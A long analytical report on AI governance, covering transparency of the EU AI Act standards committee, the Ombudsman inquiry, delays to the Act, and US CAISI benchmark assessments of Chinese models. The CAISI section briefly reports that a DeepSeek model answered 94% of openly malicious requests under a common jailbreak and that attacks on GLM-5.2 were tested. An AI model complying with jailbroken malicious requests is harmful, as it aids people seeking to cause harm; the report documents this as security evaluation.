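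## Standards committees and the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces and courts, to have proper risk management and data governance. It does not define how much risk is acceptable or how much bias a system may have. The Act leaves much of this detail to a committee of more than 200 experts, who have to settle it in harmonised standards. Following these standards will be the easiest way for a company to comply with the law. Nobody publishes a list of the experts or their employers, so it is harder for outsiders to know whom to ask about the committee's reasons than about a company's reasons for its own safety thresholds.

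### From request to legal effect

A harmonised standard begins when the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks one or more of three recognised standards organizations to write it. For high-risk AI, the Commission sent its request to two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 and amended it in 2025. It left out the third, ETSI, reportedly because US and Chinese companies had become dominant there, according to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

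CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, appoint experts who draft the standards by consensus in its working groups. Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national body. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organizations that may also comment, including trade unions and equality bodies. The national bodies then hold a formal vote.

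The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament and member states can still object, and the Commission may then withdraw the citation.

| Step | Who decides | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | The request itself |
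| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | A work programme and newsletters, but no minutes or working papers |
| Public enquiry | Experts, after outside comments | The draft, but not the experts' discussion of the comments |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | The result, but usually not how each body reached its position |
| Assessment | Commission | The checklist of criteria |
| Citation | Commission | The decision and the final standard |

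Outsiders can therefore follow the beginning and end of the process, but not the part where experts decide what the standard will require. The Commission has a legal duty to state reasons for its decision to cite the standard, but not for the experts' choices.

Outsiders can compare the published checklist with the resulting standards. One criterion, as the European Commission summarised it in February 2026, is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company that supplies it. Yet the first standard to pass was about how companies manage quality. An innocent explanation is that Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system.

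### Counting the committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of JTC 21's members. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others those people had named, and found a few more in material such as speaker profiles. Of the 143 people they identified, 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 universities or think tanks, and 13 civil society. Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

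Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every membership. It sees no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely to appear, but consultants may have been, because they can attract clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while civil servants gain little from doing so. The Commission put the membership at more than 200. If it was exactly 200 and all 143 people on the list were members, the share from companies and consultancies could have been anywhere between 39% and 68%.

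The committee's secretariat did not answer a request for a list of participants. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry had a majority, but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards and added that civil society had more experts than usual. A year later, however, it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that outsiders can't open.

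The membership may not have changed much between the two counts. In the 2025 count, 65 of the 143 people came from neither companies nor consultancies. If seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, companies and consultancies would have lost their majority. Who pays those consultants therefore matters more than either headline figure, and they do not have to declare it publicly.

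Some national bodies publish the membership of their own AI committees, which is better evidence than membership lists reconstructed from LinkedIn. These committees also matter more, since the national bodies cast the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

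### What membership shows about motives

Even a complete list of the experts' employers would not show why they supported a particular clause. Companies want different things from a standard. DEKRA, which had two people in the count, tests and certifies products, so demanding requirements could bring it business. A small developer might accept a strict rule if it was clear and cheap to follow. Industry experts may also oppose a requirement because it would not work, which they are often best placed to know.

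Outsiders can learn somewhat more about motives from interviews. Corporate Europe Observatory spoke to more than ten people active in European AI standards. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that global companies benefit when European standards stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. One anonymous expert had heard people from seven countries express very similar opinions, and later realised that they all had the same line manager. Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often starts with a blank page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

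These accounts show how a company could have more influence than its number of seats suggests. They are weaker evidence of insincerity, because seven colleagues can all believe the argument they have agreed to make. A campaign group also chose whom to quote, and several of its sources represent interests that compete with those of the large companies.

Companies with a strong presence on a standards committee do not always get the result they want, as in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for how organizations manage AI. One expert who sat on both the European and the international committee said US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it for quality management. The Microsoft employee who had edited it was also the editor of the European project. In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to the organization, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's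 health, safety and fundamental rights. The expert said the international definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary.

The companies had a respectable reason for their position, since a firm that sells worldwide would rather follow one standard than two. They would also have saved money if the weaker standard had been adopted. No public evidence shows which reason mattered more to them. The Commission's reason is easier to check, because anyone can compare the two definitions of risk.

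Civil society also has some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organization ANEC has experts in every working group. All three receive EU money to take part, but none can vote on the finished standard.

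### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which contained 13 questions. She also asked to inspect a list of the members and their affiliations.

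Anjinho doubted the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how. The EU's Court of Justice had held in 2016 that the Commission must monitor their work in detail. In 2024 the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026, now accepting that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. It complained that its critics had quoted it incompletely, because it had also said it was "empowered to review standards" and to decide whether to endorse them. But the reply left out a word, since in January 2025 the Commission had written that it was "only empowered" to do this. Corporate Europe Observatory had also shortened a quotation, presenting CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct as a flat ban on revealing who takes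 part. The full sentence applies to people using information that is not in the official minutes, and allows disclosure with consent.

In its reply, the European Commission said that the department in charge held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive agendas or minutes "directly". It said the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. Yet five officials from one of its units could open the committee's folders on that platform, and in January 2025 the Commission had said that CEN-CENELEC uploads the minutes there after each meeting, with the names of those present. Its statement about the minutes seems true in the narrow sense that nobody sent them to the department, but it gives a misleading impression of what officials could find out, especially as seven of them were registered as observers.

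The Commission's reasons for keeping the documents closed also changed somewhat. In 2025 it cited personal data and copyright. In 2026 it argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, and that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law. Copyright and commercial interests overlap, since the two organizations' members sell standards, so these may be the same argument. But neither explains why nobody could publish the number of experts from each kind of employer. Privacy is not a complete explanation either, since several national bodies publish their lists.

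The complainant had suggested rules like those for the European Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of expertise. This is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but not against naming their employers.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for its cooperation, which included getting documents and information from the standards organizations for her to inspect. She said that transparency remained unresolved. The Court had ruled on finished standards but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission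 had the legal means to demand more openness. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency, as announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An Ombudsman can put public pressure on the Commission but can't compel it to act.

### Why the minutes matter

Suppose an early draft of a standard says that a provider "shall" measure its system's error rates for different ethnic groups, but the final version says "should" after a delegate argues that no reliable method exists. That may be the actual reason, or the delegate's employer may have a product that would have failed.

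With the minutes and working papers, an outsider could check whether the same delegate had accepted equally uncertain methods in other clauses, whether anyone had offered a workable alternative, and when the argument first came up. Such tests of consistency and timing helped to expose the stated reasons for Dual_EC_DRBG and the census question. An outsider who has only the final text can't apply them and may not know that the wording changed.

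Open minutes would not always show why a committee made its decision. A committee can lack a single reason even when each member votes honestly, as the doctrinal paradox shows. Shrishak also said that large companies do much of their work in the national committees before an issue reaches the European level. Experts who knew the public would read the minutes might move their franker discussions elsewhere.

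At present, however, the secrecy protects sincere members no better than insincere ones, since an industry expert who opposed a clause for sound technical reasons can't use the record to prove it. Even in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to open up the process, the editors had to tell readers that all ongoing projects were confidential and refer them to their national bodies.

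### The October 2025 shortcut

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but most were far from ready. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed the public enquiry could be published without a formal vote. Their stated reason was speed, and they aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026.

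The small drafting group served that purpose better than skipping the formal vote, because it addressed the main cause of delay. A formal vote takes about two months. Drafting can take much longer, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone had held up work on quality management for more than a year. Skipping the vote saved comparatively little time and removed the national bodies' last chance to reject a text that had changed after the enquiry.

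Some committee members objected to the drafting group, with good reason. Civil society organizations have no vote, so they depend on persuading people in the working groups, and several told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference there. Moving the drafting to a smaller group could take away their main source of influence. But few people had been doing the writing anyway. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

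Speed was very probably an actual reason for the decision. The delay was real, and the Commission was pressing CEN and CENELEC to deal with it. But someone who wanted fewer people to have a say could have supported the same measures and given the same reason. To rule this out, an outsider would need to know who chose the small group and which other ways of saving time the two organizations rejected.

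CEN-CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. It specifies how a provider of AI systems should organize its quality management. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October, nearly three and a half years after the original request, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow the standard are now presumed to comply with Article 17.

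EN 18286 is weak evidence that the shortcut worked. Its draft went to public enquiry at the end of October 2025, so the new drafting group can have had little part in writing it. It also covers only one of the Act's requirements, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite still in development. The consumer group ANEC, at least, does not appear to feel shut out. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it says its experts contributed from the beginning and welcomes the result as a stronger safeguard for consumers. ANEC has a reason to advertise its influence, but it could also have stayed silent.

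### Late standards as a reason to delay the law

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly ruled one out. In November it proposed a delay, saying that the standards and other support companies needed were late.

The Commission changed its mind after CEN and CENELEC had set the end of 2026 as their target in October. Even with the shortcut, that meant the duties would start before the standards existed. The change looks like a concession to industry, but the proposal also fitted its stated reason closely. The duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help was available, with a final deadline in case that never happened.

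Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, came into force less than a week before the original deadline. The duties for systems in listed areas such as education and employment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council of the EU (2026) followed on 29 June, both before CEN-CENELEC had adopted any of the standards.

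The standards were late, which was a problem and very likely one of the actual reasons for a delay, but this does not fully explain the delay that lawmakers chose. A company can now use a cited standard for quality management, yet it has until December 2027 to meet that duty. If the other standards are late again, the duties they cover will start anyway. Fixed dates also make planning easier, which is a separate reason from the lack of standards.

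The Commission could also have filled the gap itself, since Article 41 of the Act allows it to write "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it said that it was not planning to do so, because it valued the consensus that the standards process produces, although it might issue guidance. This shows that the Commission preferred a delay to taking over the work, but it does not make the stated reason a pretext, since writing the specifications would also have taken time and expertise.

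Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large technology companies were slowing JTC 21 down on purpose, but they gave no proof. EN 18286 is some evidence against a simple version of this theory, because quality management was the subject of the longest known dispute but still produced the first finished standard. However, a rule that starts only when its standards are ready gives opponents a reason to delay the drafting. The fixed dates largely remove that reason, if companies believe lawmakers will not move them again.

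### The Code of Practice

The EU used a different procedure for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and published their names. The Commission received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organizations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The chairs released the first draft in November 2024, then two more drafts, and the final version came out in July 2025.

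Because the drafts were public, outsiders could see what changed and when. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to address. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. Critics could object before the text was final, and they knew whom to ask for an explanation. A similar change inside a JTC 21 working group would have left no public record.

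The drafts do not show why the chairs made the change. They could defend it by arguing that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, whereas much simpler software can discriminate. Developers that wanted fewer obligations would also have welcomed it. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. An outsider could compare the text before and after such a workshop, but could not tell whether the workshop had caused the difference. In January 2025, when only the early drafts existed, the group predicted that developers would do most of the work.

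Publication also allowed outsiders to compare the Code with the law from the first draft onwards. With a harmonised standard, they have to wait for the public enquiry, by which time the experts have already made most of their choices. In 2026 the Ombudsman was examining possible gaps between the Code and the law, including on the reporting of energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She closed the energy inquiry that October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

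## Government testing of foreign models

Governments also test AI models themselves. The United States tests models from Chinese companies and publishes the results, so outsiders can compare its choice of benchmarks with the developers' choices.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, tested V4 Pro that month on benchmarks that CAISI chose, and found it similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

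DeepSeek and CAISI both had an interest in the result. DeepSeek wants people to use its models, and CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which wants American companies to stay ahead. They disagree about which tests should count, but they don't seem to disagree about how V4 Pro does on a given test. When CAISI reran the science benchmark GPQA Diamond to check its setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's score.

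### How CAISI turns many tests into one number

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. It then combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Given a record of which students answered which questions correctly, the method estimates how able each student is and how difficult each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

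p = σ(θ − δ),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI used to look for strategic reporting. The further a model's ability exceeds the difficulty of a task, the better its chance of solving it. CAISI's formula leaves out Epoch's extra number for how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

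CAISI reports ability in points. Every 200 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by about three, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5, the strongest US model in the comparison, has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so

(1,260 − 800) / 200 = 2.3, and 3^2.3 ≈ 12.

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are thus about 12 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 96% chance, GPT-5.5 should have 99.7%, so an easy test can hide a large difference in ability.

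Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 10 and 16. This range allows for chance in the results but not for the choice of benchmarks.

That choice can affect a model's score because this formula gives each model only one ability estimate. If a model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking, its score depends on how much of each the tester includes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, lists "test-free measurement" among the formula's special properties. In theory, because the method accounts for difficulty, a hard test and an easy one should give a model the same estimate, apart from noise. But *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) warns that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions for which statisticians designed these methods.

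DeepSeek's and CAISI's results are closer in points than "two months" and "eight months" suggest. Opus 4.6 has 999 points, 199 more than V4 Pro. The two models are about level in DeepSeek's data, while CAISI's results give Opus 4.6 three times V4 Pro's odds of success.

### Where the gap comes from

| Benchmark | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
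| PortBench (software) | no | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | yes | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | yes | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | no | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | yes | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | yes | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
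| SMT 2025 (maths) | yes | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 33 to 39 points on these three tests and by no more than seven on the other six. The widest gap, on CTF-Archive-Diamond, is the least certain because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only part of the test.

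On the other six tests, CAISI's results support DeepSeek's claim. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of them and trails it by one point on GPQA Diamond and five points on SWE-bench Verified.

CAISI's weights make the three difficult tests count for more. A plain average of the nine scores puts GPT-5.5 about 14 points ahead. Averaging by domain, as CAISI does, increases the lead to 20 points, because the three maths tests then count as one domain while CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each count as a whole domain. The three difficult tests account for nearly 18 of those 20 points. CAISI's actual calculation also draws on older benchmarks, 16 in all, so these averages only approximate it.

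DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released, so leaving it out was not selective reporting.

CAISI's table also omits GPT-5, the model that V4 Pro supposedly matches. In a December 2025 report, CAISI gave GPT-5 scores of 63% on SWE-bench Verified and about 92% on both OTIS-AIME and SMT. V4 Pro beats it on all three. Unless CAISI changed its settings between the two reports, GPT-5 must have done better on other benchmarks for the models to match overall, but the V4 Pro report doesn't show which ones.

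### Contaminated tests or a slanted suite?

CAISI describes PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as uncontaminated. If V4 Pro had learned the answers to public tests during training, it would do well on them and worse on private tests, which is roughly what happened.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern in open-weight models generally. It measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores on each benchmark. The delay was roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. The analysis suggests that developers of open models leave some test questions in their training data, train for the tests, or both.

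Private tests can also exaggerate the delay. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software may make the models perform slightly worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings. But testing a closed model on ARC-AGI-2 sends the puzzles through its developer's systems, so US developers may have had more chance to see them than DeepSeek did. CAISI acknowledges that a limited number of third parties may have seen the puzzles.

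Two results in the table count against contamination as the main explanation. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, yet it has the widest gap. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same profile as V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had memorized far more public answers than the American models, it should have scored below GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, but it scored three points higher.

The gaps on public tests may be small for a simpler reason: several of these tests are nearly saturated. V4 Pro scores at least 96% on all three maths tests, so GPT-5.5 has almost no room to do better. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5's 81% is close to the limit implied by OpenAI's audit of faulty problems. Saturation is a weaker explanation for the five-point gap on FrontierScience, where both models score well below 100%.

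The suite may also favor US models even if every question is fair. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each count for a fifth of the total, and each is measured by a single current test. No test in the table measures how well a model works in Chinese. CAISI also ran all models with the same basic harness and the same token limits, which could lower the score of a model that needs more text to reach an answer.

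But a suite designed to embarrass DeepSeek would probably not give a fifth of its weight to maths, where V4 Pro is almost level with GPT-5.5. V4 Pro also does well on FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified, both of which OpenAI developed. And an agency concerned with national security has an obvious reason to care about hacking. CAISI's measurements therefore look sound, but the eight-month figure depends heavily on which abilities CAISI chose to count.

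### The undated commitment

CAISI says in its V4 Pro report that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and did not choose tests by their results. If outsiders could verify this, it would be strong evidence that CAISI had not picked tests to make V4 Pro look bad. But the report cites no earlier document that lists the suite, and the suites CAISI published previously do not confirm this either. Its December 2025 report used eight benchmarks, only four of which reappear in the V4 Pro table. The December report included none of the three tests that produced most of the gap.

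The statement is still plausible. CAISI published its results on 1 May, a week after V4 Pro came out. It could hardly have designed and built PortBench and run it on several models in that time, so the suite probably existed before CAISI had any results for V4 Pro.

That would not rule out CAISI choosing tests for the results it expected. In September 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in software engineering and cybersecurity, and it later added a new test in each field. It may have done so because the old tests were least adequate in these fields, or because these fields mattered most to the government, but it already knew which way the results were likely to go. A commitment to the "overall" suite also doesn't establish when CAISI decided on the weights.

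The chart is selective. One half shows benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, on which V4 Pro is roughly level with US models. The other half, according to the caption, shows benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags". The chart omits the maths results, where V4 Pro is nearly level, though CAISI published all nine scores in its table.

CAISI could have made its commitment easy to check by publishing a dated list of benchmarks and weights before DeepSeek released the model. It could have done this without revealing any PortBench tasks.

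### From DeepSeek V3.1 to Kimi K3

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, gave outsiders more reason to suspect a political purpose. It compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

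CAISI's wording was more cautious than Lutnick's. MeriTalk quotes its disclaimer that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". Lutnick's conclusion does not follow from the performance results, because a model can be weak without being dangerous. The security results support it better. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

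The claim that "American AI dominates" was true of the best closed models but not of open ones. According to scores in CAISI's later report on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six of the eight benchmarks and lost on the two cybersecurity tests.

CAISI's cost comparisons suggest that it was not looking only for bad news about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026 it compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model similar enough in performance and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI listed this result among its key findings, though it could have left the comparison out.

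CAISI's test of political content is more one-sided. The Kimi K2 Thinking report gives each model a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI presents the score as a measure of censorship, but repeating a government's claims is not the same as refusing to discuss a subject. The test also doesn't check whether models repeat the talking points of any other government, including the American one. That choice fits CAISI's stated task, which includes looking for "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI, but it means the score can't show which country's models are less biased overall. CAISI's later report on V4 Pro does not include the score, and neither does its report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

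Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, then four months old. Both gaps are shorter than the eight months CAISI had reported for V4 Pro.

CAISI changed its suite again for this report. It added the hacking benchmark ExploitBench and, without giving a reason, dropped ARC-AGI-2, which had counted heavily against the Chinese model V4 Pro. For the maths tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. But CAISI rejected Z.ai's claim that its model ranks between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, finding it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

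According to the report, none of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, but the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did.

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi took control of the target in none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The report does not name those US models, so readers can't work out how many months Kimi was behind. Kimi's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone. The agencies disclose this and give the score a wider margin of error, but it measures a narrower ability than the scores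 they gave other models.

### Other estimates of the lag

Other organizations have estimated how far behind Chinese or open-weight models are. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but the two categories are not the same.

Epoch AI (2026) compares open models with closed ones on its general capability index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, as does an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

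| Chooser | Models | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Benchmarks in its own report | about 2 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five domains | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |
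| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Each of these estimates is the number of months between the release of a recent model and the release of the earliest leading model that was equally good. The estimates do not predict how long the recent model's developer will need to match today's best model.

Epoch's figure of four months and CAISI's of eight are compatible in principle, because Epoch averages over several months and several models, while CAISI's figure is for one model on a suite with more weight on hacking and abstract puzzles. Epoch's scores are also imprecise. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, released in the same month as V4 Pro, 151.6 points, with an interval from 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which were released more than eight months apart. Some of this uncertainty probably affects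 all models in the same way, so the ranking may be more reliable than the interval suggests.

The estimates for GLM-5.2 can be compared more closely because they cover the same model. GLM-5.2 is about six months behind on CAISI's general suite and 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, so CAISI's choice of tests seems to produce a longer lag. On hacking, however, CAISI estimates a lag of about four months, which is at the short end of the range given by Britain's AISI. If CAISI were choosing its cyber tests to make Chinese models look weak, it would probably report a longer lag than AISI does.

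The two sides can also choose different units to measure the gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A small gap in scores and a long gap in months can both be correct. The report that put V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier also put it three percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SMT 2025.

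## Government safety and security requirements for AI

Governments test AI models, and they also decide which AI risks a public institute should study, what a model must do before it can be sold, and which suppliers are too risky to use. Officials in Britain, the United States and China have cited "security" as a reason for such decisions, applying the word to biological weapons, insults to a country's image and a contract dispute.

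### New names for two institutes

When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government said the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The official reason was a stronger focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But Kyle also said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change".

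US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He said "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

| | Added | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office | Bias | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
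| US | Rival countries' AI, foreign influence, resistance to foreign regulation | Fairness and "responsible AI" | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |

In March 2025, before the American institute changed its name, Wired magazine reported that the institute's new agreement for outside research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and instead included a request that partners reduce "ideological bias".

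Kyle's stated reason doesn't fully explain the British change, because the institute had been testing models for help with weapons and cyberattacks from the start. Britain may also have wanted to please Washington. Three days before Kyle's announcement, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The timing fits, but no public record shows that a wish to please Washington influenced Kyle, and he was speaking at a security conference in Munich, where an emphasis on security would be expected anyway. Economic growth was another, openly stated motive. The government's announcement linked the new name to its growth plan and included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

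The institute's later conduct mostly supports Kyle's claim of continuity. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and this problem has little to do with criminals or hostile states. The main exception was bias, which was explicitly removed from the institute's remit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, objected to the removal.

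Lutnick's reason is harder to reconcile with the record. The American institute had no power to regulate; it wrote voluntary guidance and tested models with their developers' agreement. Lutnick may have feared that the guidance would become law, but he cited no innovator it had limited. President Trump had already revoked the order by his predecessor, Joe Biden, that gave the institute much of its work, so a wish to break with Biden explains the new name at least as well. Commercial aims were certainly part of the reason, since Lutnick's statement says that CAISI should help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

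### "Unbiased" AI for the US government

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The White House also said the government should buy large language models only from developers that keep them objective and free from "top-down ideological bias".

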